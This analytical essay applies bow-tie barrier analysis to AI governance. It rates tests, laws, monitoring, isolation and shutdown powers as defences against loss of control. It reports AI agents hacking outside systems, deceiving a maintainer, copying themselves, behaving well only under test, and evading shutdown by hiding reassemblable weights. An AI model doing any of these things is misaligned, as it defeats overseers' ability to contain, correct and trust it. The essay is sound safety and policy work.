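| Physical | Blocks the way | Wall | Server with no network connection |
| Functional | Sets a condition that somebody or something must meet first | Lock, password | Software that releases a model's weights only after two people approve |
| Symbolic | Needs someone to interpret it | Sign | Warning on an engineer's screen |
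| Incorporeal | Exists only in what people know | Rule, law | Ban on releasing an untested model |

A law works only through people who know it and obey it, so it can restrain an AI system only through them. Unlike a wall, it doesn't stop someone who has never heard of it or who badly wants to break it, unless someone else enforces it.

Blomkvist and colleagues studied what protects elderly patients in Sweden from medication mistakes at home. They spent 25 hours observing carers and then checked their list of barriers with staff. Nearly all the barriers were there to prevent mistakes, and very few would have limited the harm afterwards. A few of the barriers were physical, including the medicine cabinet and an egg cup, but most were symbolic or incorporeal. The researchers expect the same reliance on signs and rules in most services that run on laws, authority and permissions, and AI governance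 is surely one of them.

Hollnagel would count a no-smoking sign as a barrier. Schupp, Smith and colleagues disagree in *Integrating Human Factors in the Design of Safety Critical Systems*, arguing that the barrier also includes where the sign hangs, who maintains it, and whether smokers understand what it means and why it is there. They similarly describe a brake as only the acting part of a system that must also include detecting an obstacle and deciding to stop.

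Their version suits laws better. The text of a statute is like the sign, and the barrier also includes the officials who find out about violations, the people with authority to respond and whatever they use to enforce a decision. CCPS would classify some of this differently, treating training as a degradation control rather than a component, but it would not accept the text alone as a barrier either.

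Legislators can sometimes turn a law into a stronger kind of barrier. A ban on large training runs without a licence is incorporeal, because anyone with the necessary computers can ignore it. If the law also makes data centres install software that blocks such a run until it has verified a licence, the barrier becomes functional, because the precondition is built into the machines. Someone still has to make the data centres install the software.

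### A government test before release

Suppose a law requires a government body to test every highly capable model before its developer releases it. The threat on this line of the bow-tie diagram is that a developer is about to release a model that will copy itself to outside computers whenever it can. If the release goes ahead, the developer may soon be unable to shut down every copy.

In the weaker form of the law, the developer gives the model to the public body a month before release, and the body tests it and sends back a report. The body only detects problems, while the developer decides how to respond and carries out that decision. The test is therefore one part of a barrier, and the other parts are left to a company that has spent a great deal on the model and has customers waiting for it. In the stronger form, the body can forbid the release and order cloud providers not to run the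 model if the developer disobeys.

Some invented figures show how much the power to block is worth. Let $d$ be the chance that the tests expose a dangerous model, $c$ the chance that whoever decides then orders a stop, and $a$ the chance that the stop takes effect in time. The barrier works only if all three go right, so its probability of failure on demand is

$$p = 1 - d\,c\,a$$

Suppose the tests expose 80 per cent of dangerous models. If the body has no power to block models, the developer holds back half of those exposed, and holding back always works. The barrier then fails with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.6$. If the body has the power, it blocks 90 per cent of the exposed models and 95 per cent of its orders take effect, so the failure probability is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.316$, almost half as high. Better testing also helps more when the body has this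 power. If the tests expose 95 per cent of dangerous models instead of 80, the failure probability falls by 0.128 with the power and by 0.075 without it.

A barrier that fails nearly one time in three is a poor one. An analyst could miss this by drawing the tests, the power to block and the enforcement as three separate barriers, which is an easy mistake because they look like three measures on a list of policies. Multiplying their individual chances of failure (0.2, 0.1 and 0.05) gives 0.001, so the line appears about 300 times safer than it is. That calculation assumes any one of the three is enough to keep the line safe, when in fact all three have to work.

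How well a public body works as a barrier also depends on what happens if it does nothing. If the developer may go ahead unless it hears an objection within a month, a shortage of testers lets a dangerous model through. If the developer needs written permission, the same shortage holds up every model. Engineers would call the second arrangement fail-safe, but it delays harmless models too, and a body with a long queue of them will come under pressure to approve them quickly.

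The test must also be independent of the developer's own. Schupp and colleagues discuss breast cancer screening, where a second radiologist may examine the same X-ray as the first and make the same mistake, because both do the same task. A government body that reruns the developer's tests has the same problem, so different tests would be better. Even then, both sets of tests could fail if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because the threat would be disabling both barriers.

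The barrier is auditable if someone can test it. Engineers could train a model to copy itself inside a sealed network, then submit it for testing alongside genuine models without telling the testers. The engineers would record whether the testers noticed, whether anyone ordered a stop, and how long each step took.

A law that requires a government test for release does not cover what a model does before then. In one of Koessler and Schuett's diagrams, a model copies itself during or just after training, when it has no customers. That line of the diagram needs its own barrier, and the government test should not appear on it unless the law also covers models that the developer uses internally.

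### Ten kinds of measure

The table applies the same reasoning to ten common kinds of measure. It describes each in its usual form, since a particular law or policy can rank higher or lower depending on its contents. A safety framework (third row) is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards.

| Measure | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Barrier | The authority examines the model, can refuse permission and can enforce the refusal. |
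| Duty to evaluate models | Part of a barrier (detect) | The results reveal a danger, but nobody has to stop. |
| Published safety framework | Part of a barrier (decide) | It says which results should lead to a stop. Staff still have to run the tests and obey the policy. |
| Whistleblower protection | Degradation control | It helps warnings get out when managers suppress test results, but it doesn't halt a system. |
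| Liability | None of these | It gives developers a reason to maintain all their barriers, without acting on any particular threat. |
| Incident reporting | Degradation control | Other developers learn which barriers failed and can repair their own. |
| Compute monitoring | Part of a barrier (detect) | It shows who is using large amounts of computing power, and someone else must intervene. |
| International principles | None of these | Nobody has the job of detecting a violation or the power to stop it. |
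| Emergency shutdown powers | Part of a barrier (decide) | An official may order a stop, but needs a warning first and someone who can cut off the servers. |
| Public pressure | None of these | Nobody has to respond to it, and nobody can test in advance whether it will work. |

Licensing is the only complete barrier, and it is complete only because the authority in this version examines the model itself. A licence that any company could get by filling in a form and paying a fee would not stop anything.

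Some measures that are incomplete on their own can be combined into one mitigating barrier. For example, compute monitoring can detect a runaway copy of an AI system on rented servers, emergency powers let an official order a shutdown, and the cloud provider's staff can carry it out. This works only if they act quickly enough and the copy is on servers the provider controls. The diagram should show the combination as one box, even if a country has to pass two laws and sign a contract with every provider to create it.

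The speed of reporting can also change a classification. An incident report that arrives after three weeks helps other developers fix their barriers. If the developer must call an emergency line within the hour, the report may reach someone who can still stop the system, so it becomes the detecting part of a mitigating barrier.

### Are the tests too strict?

A policy researcher could fairly object that engineers designed these tests for valves. Governance works largely through many pressures, such as the fear of lawsuits, the opinion of colleagues and the attention of journalists. None of these stops a threat by itself, so a method that counts only measures that can would leave the diagram of a fairly well-governed industry almost empty. The Swedish carers' rules and lists would also do poorly on these tests, although patients mostly get the right medicine. A ministry looking for savings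 might then cut whatever the diagram leaves out.

The objection has some support from within the oil industry. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum by the Norwegian petroleum safety regulator (PSA), uses a looser definition, under which a barrier need only influence a sequence of events deliberately. It counts people with defined roles as "organisational elements" of a barrier and their tasks as "operational elements". The regulator revised its guidance partly because its inspectors had found companies concentrating on equipment and neglecting what people contribute.

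Even under the looser definition, fewer AI measures would count as barriers than it seems. PSA wants companies to specify "who does what with which equipment" when something goes wrong, and to set requirements for each element, including response times. International principles and public pressure can't provide that information. The stricter tests, meanwhile, don't exclude all rules and procedures. In a bow-tie for a crane, where the threat is a load too heavy to lift, McLeod and Randle accept the planning and lifting procedure as a barrier. The driver's competence is one of five measures that support it.

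Measures that fail the tests can stay on the diagram as degradation controls, attached to the barrier they protect. MDDUS's *Building barriers*, which applies these ideas to health care, classes a checklist as a safeguard rather than a barrier, because it depends on motivated teams and a supportive workplace. The distinction matters in medicine because some errors count as "wholly preventable", which is a harsh description if a checklist was the only protection against them.

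If an analyst applies the tests to AI governance and finds very few barriers, the diagram shows that on many lines nobody has both the power and the means to stop the threat. McLeod and Randle go further and argue that an organisation unwilling to commit the time and money to keep a barrier working must stop calling it one. This would disqualify some measures that look complete on paper, such as a licensing authority with two inspectors and forty models to examine.

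A measure that isn't a barrier can still reduce the risk as much as one that is. Suppose a line has two independent barriers that each fail three times in ten, so that $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$ of the threats get through. Adding a third independent barrier that fails half the time reduces this to 0.045. If strict liability instead makes the developer maintain the two existing barriers better, so that each fails only twice in ten, the figure falls to $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, slightly lower than with the third barrier. Liability may also improve the barriers on every other line. It has no box on the diagram because it works by lowering the barriers' failure rates, which a qualitative bow-tie doesn't show.

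## Which barriers stand before loss of control?

The left side of the working bow-tie starts with three threats. A developer may run a model with harmful tendencies that its tests missed, a test or work environment may be less isolated than its operators believe, or a model's weights may reach someone who runs them without safeguards. Each of these descriptions includes a failed barrier, namely the tests, the isolation or the security around the weights, so the threat boxes below instead describe what those barriers are there to stop. The last threat takes up two lines because weights can leave a company by theft or by publication, and different barriers apply to each.

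```
THREAT                    PREVENTIVE BARRIERS                                   TOP EVENT

Developer runs a      --> Own tests     --> Government    --> Monitoring    --> Developer
model with harmful        and stop rule     test and          and halt          cannot stop,
tendencies                [partly]          power to block    [partly]          contain or

[unknown]                           reverse what

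one of its
AI agent tries to     --> Isolation     --------------------> Monitoring    --> AI systems
reach outside systems     [partly]                            and halt          is doing

[partly]

Outsider tries to     --> Security of   -------------------------------------->
steal the weights         the weights
                          [unknown]

Developer plans to    --> Own tests     --> Outside veto  -------------------->
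publish the weights       and stop rule     [not in place]
                          [partly]
```

The brackets give each barrier's condition in December 2026. "Working" means the barrier has passed realistic tests or has repeatedly stopped the threat, and no barrier on this side is rated that way. "Partly" means somebody can detect the problem, decide and act, but at least one of these steps is unreliable. "Not in place" means one of the steps is missing, and "unknown" means outsiders cannot tell.

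### A model with harmful tendencies

The first barrier is the developer's own testing and its safety framework, which describes when to stop development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists what these frameworks share. Companies commit to halting development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. They also intend to run tests that don't underestimate the model's capabilities, to set a timetable for those tests, and to let people inside and outside the company check that it follows its policy.

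Tests detect the threat, the company's leaders decide how to respond, and its engineers carry out the decision. The tests are a weak point because most frameworks were developed to assess a model's capabilities, while loss of control concerns its tendencies. Google DeepMind widened its framework in September 2025 to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. A test for such interference is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere.

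The decision is a weak point too, because the people who make it also have a model to sell. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it dropped that unilateral promise from the third version of its policy.

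Companies sometimes choose to slow down for safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. According to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, no incident had forced the delay. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Both companies have this barrier, but whether it operates depends on what management decides at the time.

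### What the laws add

California, New York and Illinois have made parts of these frameworks compulsory. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no one the power to stop a model.

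SB 53 is therefore a degradation control. It guards against a company quietly ignoring its own stop rule, but it is only as strict as the rule the company wrote. The company can loosen that rule if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

New York came closer to creating a barrier, because the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

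The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The postponements that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concern the act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

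The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can itself examine a model, including through access to the source code, and can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore detect a problem and decide on a response, but the developer has to act, and it might not if it expects the model to earn more than the fine. The powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short to show how fast the Commission would move. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which seems slow when a system is already misbehaving.

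The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with these duties. Developers that sign it agree to write a framework, decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, and not go ahead with a model that poses them. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. These commitments strengthen a company's own stop rule, but the company remains in charge of it.

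| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can stop a model with it? | Place on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody | Degradation control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Nobody | Degradation control, not in place |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission, if the developer obeys | Barrier for models on the EU market, condition unknown |
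| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer | Degradation control |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary, details secret | Nobody, on its own terms | Part of a barrier (detect) |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | The developer | Mostly degradation controls |

The last row refers to a short document that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models during training and use, an internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a board committee should receive all the reports. Only the monitoring could interrupt a threat, and the other layers are there to keep it working. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. According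 to Basu, Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

Monitoring is the last barrier on this line. A person or program watches what the model does and halts it while the company still can. Anthropic had no live monitoring during the test incidents of 2026 and has been trying out monitors since, with mixed results, so "partly" is a fair rating for Anthropic. Other companies may rate higher or lower.

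### An environment with a way out

Of the barriers on the left side of the diagram, isolation comes closest to a physical wall, but gaps in it produce no warning.

Holes in these barriers can last a long time. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security test. Two barriers failed. Isolation should have kept the models apart, and monitoring should have revealed within days that it had not.

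Engineers could test the barrier before each run by starting a harmless program inside the environment and having it try to contact an outside server and every other copy of the model. If any message arrives, the run doesn't begin. The test takes minutes, anyone can repeat it, and an auditor could check the barrier by asking for the log.

Strict isolation works for tests but not for ordinary work. A company that uses AI agents to write and run its software has to give them access to code, data and often the internet. Only the limits on their permissions isolate these agents, and every permission that makes an agent more useful also gives it more to misuse. In these deployments, most of the protection has to come from monitoring.

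Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies how to isolate a model. Other companies could learn about containment weaknesses from incident reports, but California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls can also count, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model breaks into a system without hurting or deceiving anyone, the incident could fall outside both criteria. After the containment failures of 2026, the legal research group LawAI called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more insight into how companies use models internally. This line would benefit from all of these as degradation controls.

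### Weights in other hands

The company's own security is the only barrier against theft of the model. Its staff or software must notice an intruder, decide that the alarm is real and cut the connection before the model file has been copied out. Testing or monitoring the model does little to stop someone from stealing it, so a second barrier is hard to find.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, names well-resourced states among the likely attackers. It recommends that developers defend against insiders as well as outsiders, test their defences regularly and share the details with a government agency on request. Until an agency has these details, nobody outside the company knows the condition of this barrier. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that the company did not consider its security good enough for its next model, though that security may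 have been adequate for the current one.

California's reporting rules count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, by which time the thief has already been running the model. The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, and expressly includes weights leaving the company, even if the model itself removed them. Both reports come too late to prevent the top event, but the European one might reach people who can still limit the consequences.

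A dangerous model's weights can spread without theft if the developer publishes them. The only barriers on this path are the developer's tests and its own decision whether to publish. No American authority has a settled power to forbid a company to publish such weights. In Europe, the Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal, but this does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. On this line of the diagram, the useful place to apply them is just before publication.

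### The power that Washington improvised

In June 2026, the US government had very little formal power to act on a dangerous model. In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licence or clearance requirement, as Al Habtoor Research Centre notes, and it dealt mainly with cybersecurity, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Officials who found something alarming within the 30 days could tell the company, but they had to rely on the company to act.

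Ten days later, the administration stopped a model anyway. Cai and Haslett (2026) reconstruct the events in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday, Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the White House that people could get round the model's guardrails. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and senior staff met on Friday morning.

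That day, the Commerce Department used export controls to tell Anthropic, by letter, to shut off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. In the meantime, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to users the government had vetted. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) adds that OpenAI did this under pressure and did not want it to become the long-term default.

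All three elements of a barrier were present. Amazon detected the problem, officials decided, and Anthropic acted. The process took three days from the release, which is quick for a government and fast enough for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Three days would be too slow to contain a model that could copy itself to other servers in six hours.

The letter was also a poor fit for this threat. It restricted who could use the models, as export controls do, but a user's nationality matters little if the danger is the model's own behaviour. A company that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and its American engineers could have kept running the models internally. Both models went offline because of a gap in Anthropic's customer records.

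It is also unclear what triggered the process. A senior official cited in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's reckless response to concerns about vulnerabilities, which had made the government lose trust in the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions a suspicion that the model itself had not seriously alarmed officials, who had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over military uses of its models. If either account is even partly right, an equally dangerous model from a company on better terms with the White House might have stayed online.

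It is unclear whether a power like this can be a barrier if nobody can audit it. The administration reportedly completed its framework for advanced models in early August, and has kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that it is unclear even which models the framework covers, and who may read it. Without a published standard, an outsider can't check whether officials would notice the next dangerous model or how long they would take.

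The record is no substitute for an audit. If a barrier has met $n$ demands without failing, and the demands were alike and independent, the highest failure probability that is still consistent with this record at the usual 95 per cent confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For one success, this gives 0.95. Counting GPT-5.6 as a second success lowers it to 0.78. The government would need 29 successes in a row to show that the barrier fails less than one time in ten. It can't wait for 29 dangerous models, so it would have to plant some test cases.

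The system can be audited without publishing its criteria or weaknesses. Inspectors with security clearance could submit a planted model, time the response and tell Congress only whether the system passed. This would address the best argument for secrecy, which is that a developer who knew the exact criteria could train a model to stay just below them, and that a public list of weaknesses would help attackers.

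The legal footing is also uncertain. Just Security, a legal forum, argued that the June order could not lawfully have set up a licensing scheme, because the administration had neither invoked an existing statute nor obtained a new one, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. Export controls do have a statute behind them, but Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, describes this use of them as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A company less keen than Anthropic to restore relations might sue.

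This is therefore not a barrier under the strict rule. The box stays on the diagram because the power exists and officials have used it, and because the Commission has a similar power under published rules. But anyone quantifying the American part should set its probability of failure at one until somebody has tested it.

### Amodei's five principles

The simplest repair would be a law giving the same power to a body with published rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes such a law as part of five principles for American legislation, but only one of the five would add a complete barrier.

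| Principle | Effect on the diagram |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training and internal use | Strengthens the developer's own tests and stop rule |
| Compulsory outside tests, with government power to block | Adds a barrier |
| Outside evaluators working inside each company | Strengthens the company's barriers |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Gives the other barriers more time |
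| Limit on the industry's rate of progress | Makes threats rarer |

The second principle matters most here. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for risks that include loss of control. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the proposal as saying that the government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Anthropic's June proposals referred to blocking deployment, while the broader version would also cover a model that misbehaves before release.

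Several objections to this power have circulated since June. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can end up protecting the companies already at the top, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected people to accuse Anthropic of wanting that protection. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) partly answers this concern, because it would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up would have to become very large before the rules applied to it. The concern still has some force for a company about to reach the thresholds, because it has to compete with firms that already have compliance departments.

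Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises a harder problem in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland doubts that the government can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions, but the procedure would depend on measurements that nobody knows how to make. Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to let companies weigh the risks of their own products. That seems right. Sometimes blocking the wrong model would do harm, but the government showed in June that it will block models with or without a procedure.

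Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected to the June proposals because they restricted deployment, and argued that the development of powerful AI needs to be restricted worldwide. The November version answers the objection about deployment. As for other countries, Amodei relies on keeping chips, remote computing and stolen weights away from China, which would let American companies slow down without losing their lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. If Lifland is right, the new barrier would cover only American developers, and there would be almost no barriers to prevent loss of control by developers elsewhere.

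The third principle is easier to judge. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee and could see whether a company's controls work as it describes them, but they could not stop anything. They would still be useful because Anthropic decides what goes into its long risk reports. Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei conceded this in September: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

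A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would prevent a company from immediately using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. The wait doesn't stop a model with harmful tendencies, so it fails the test for a barrier, but it gives testers time to find those tendencies before the model influences its successors. It is only useful if people spend the time testing. Suppose, for illustration, that testers have a 1 per cent chance of finding a hidden tendency on any given day. They find it within $n$ days with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 13 per cent for the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, 45 per cent for 60 days and 60 per cent for 90.

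Lifland's group has modelled how the wait would affect the speed of AI progress. If it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are middle values from very wide ranges. In the model, Anthropic's six-week postponement causes a delay of only two or three days, but the comparison is slightly unfair because the postponement was mainly meant to improve security and alignment.

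It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton found experts divided. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto whatever passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already in the House. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, all of which are degradation controls. It would also replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, so it could leave the number of barriers unchanged. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), though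 he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety badly inadequate.

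## Which barriers stand after loss of control?

On the right side of the working bow-tie, the developer has already lost control of its system, so most of the barriers depend on somebody else. The diagram shows three possible consequences, from least to most severe. The damage may stay inside the developer's computers, or reach infrastructure that other people rely on, such as banks and power grids. In the worst case, people permanently lose control of important institutions, such as a government or an army.

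```
TOP EVENT: a developer cannot stop, contain or reverse what one of its AI systems is doing
|
|--> Host cuts off servers [partly] --> Clean backups [unknown]
|    --> CONSEQUENCE 1: damage inside the developer's own systems
|
|--> Target's own defences [partly] --> Forced shutdown [not in place] --> Manual operation [unknown]
|    --> CONSEQUENCE 2: damage to outside infrastructure
|
|--> Joint shutdown by several countries [not in place] --> Institutions that can work without AI [unknown]
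     --> CONSEQUENCE 3: lasting loss of human control over important institutions
```

The brackets mean the same as on the left side, and again no barrier is rated "working". Detection and reporting have no box of their own because every active barrier starts with them. The mitigating barriers are rated worse than the preventive ones, even though the test for them is easier.

### Inside the developer's systems

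An AI agent that maintains a company's software might change the access rights and lock the engineers out. If the company rents its servers, the host can still disconnect them. A developer that owns its data centres has no separate host, so its bow-tie diagram lacks this barrier.

The host probably won't notice the problem by itself, because a runaway agent in a customer's account can look like a busy customer. In practice, the developer has to phone the host. The call takes minutes if the two companies have already agreed whom to call and how the caller will prove their identity. Otherwise the host has good reason to hesitate, since an attacker might also ask it to cut off a large customer.

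Backups can repair the damage only if at least one predates the system's first tampering. If a company keeps 30 days of copies and the system began altering code 40 days ago, every copy contains altered code. Outsiders can't tell how far back a developer's clean copies go.

### Damage to other people's systems

The first barrier outside the developer is the system's target. Hugging Face detected and contained the OpenAI agents that broke into it in July 2026. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI-based defences, which many targets lack. According to CNAS (2026), another think tank, OpenAI apparently learned of the intrusion only about a week later, when Hugging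 Face made it public. OpenAI could presumably have ended the runs if it had known, so this was not a loss of control in the sense used here. After a real loss of control, the target would have to defend itself in much the same way.

Sometimes a single person acts as the barrier. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer saw through the deception and refused the code. But the first organisations that Anthropic contacted about break-ins by its own models had not noticed them, so this barrier can be rated "partly" at best.

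If the target fails, somebody has to shut the system down against its resistance. The European and American powers on the left side of the diagram are little help because they depend on the developer, which would like to comply after loss of control but can't.

Cutting the electricity is another way to stop an AI system, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. They would also have to find the hardware. Even then, on-site backup power could keep the data centres running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful when the system is moderately dangerous and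 runs on hardware that people can identify. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds it unclear who would order an emergency shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible switches at each layer of the technology behind an AI system, so legislators who want a "kill switch" may mean different things. California and Congress produced three emergency-shutdown proposals in one week of November 2026, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that none is law yet.

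The British government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, as Jarvis (2026) confirms in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* explains that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wanted the law to let ministers direct AI companies in an emergency and restrict access to models if necessary. But *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office opposed a last-resort shutdown power in September because Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". Britain can't turn off AI as a whole, but a power over servers in Britain could still reduce the damage, which is all a mitigating barrier has to do.

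China at least has a written guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes the guide, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. Chinese authorities also classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

Delay matters most if the system can copy itself. If the number of sites running it doubles every $d$ hours, officials who need $t$ hours to act will face

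$$N = 2^{t/d}$$

sites. Suppose it doubles every six hours. A government that detects, decides and acts within 15 hours has about six sites to shut down. One that takes three days, as Washington did with Fable 5, has 4,096. The system would eventually run short of suitable hardware, but by then the shutdown would have to cover most of the hardware that suits it.

Shutting down the servers does not complete the response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment from "threat neutralization", which means removing the system before anyone restores what they switched off. A system might split its weights across thousands of home devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the weights when reports suggest that the emergency is ending. Officials would have to search for such remnants while the networks stay down, and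 the shutdown costs more each day.

That cost also affects how soon anyone dares to order a shutdown. Gruetzemacher proposes that officials use drastic measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would do. Allowing for uncertainty, a shutdown that costs $C$ and would prevent damage $L$ is worthwhile if

$$p\,L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the alarm is real. Suppose that disconnecting a region costs 10 billion dollars and a real attack would cost 100 billion. Officials should then wait until they are at least 10 per cent sure. If hospitals, shops and banks can manage by hand for a week, the disconnection might cost only 2 billion, and 2 per cent is enough. Manual operation therefore does more than limit the damage, because it lets officials act on weaker and earlier evidence.

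### What happened in rehearsals

Table-top exercises have tested some of these barriers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played a cabinet facing large-scale cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing. In the second round, an equally capable rival model appeared with published weights and few safeguards, and the cabinet lost the leverage it had held over FlowGPT's developer.

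The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. Nobody had assessed beforehand how exposed critical infrastructure was, which is why the diagram marks manual operation as "unknown". International negotiations were too slow for the crisis. The attackers in these exercises were human, so the exercises can't show how officials would cope with a system that resists them, but the same delays would occur.

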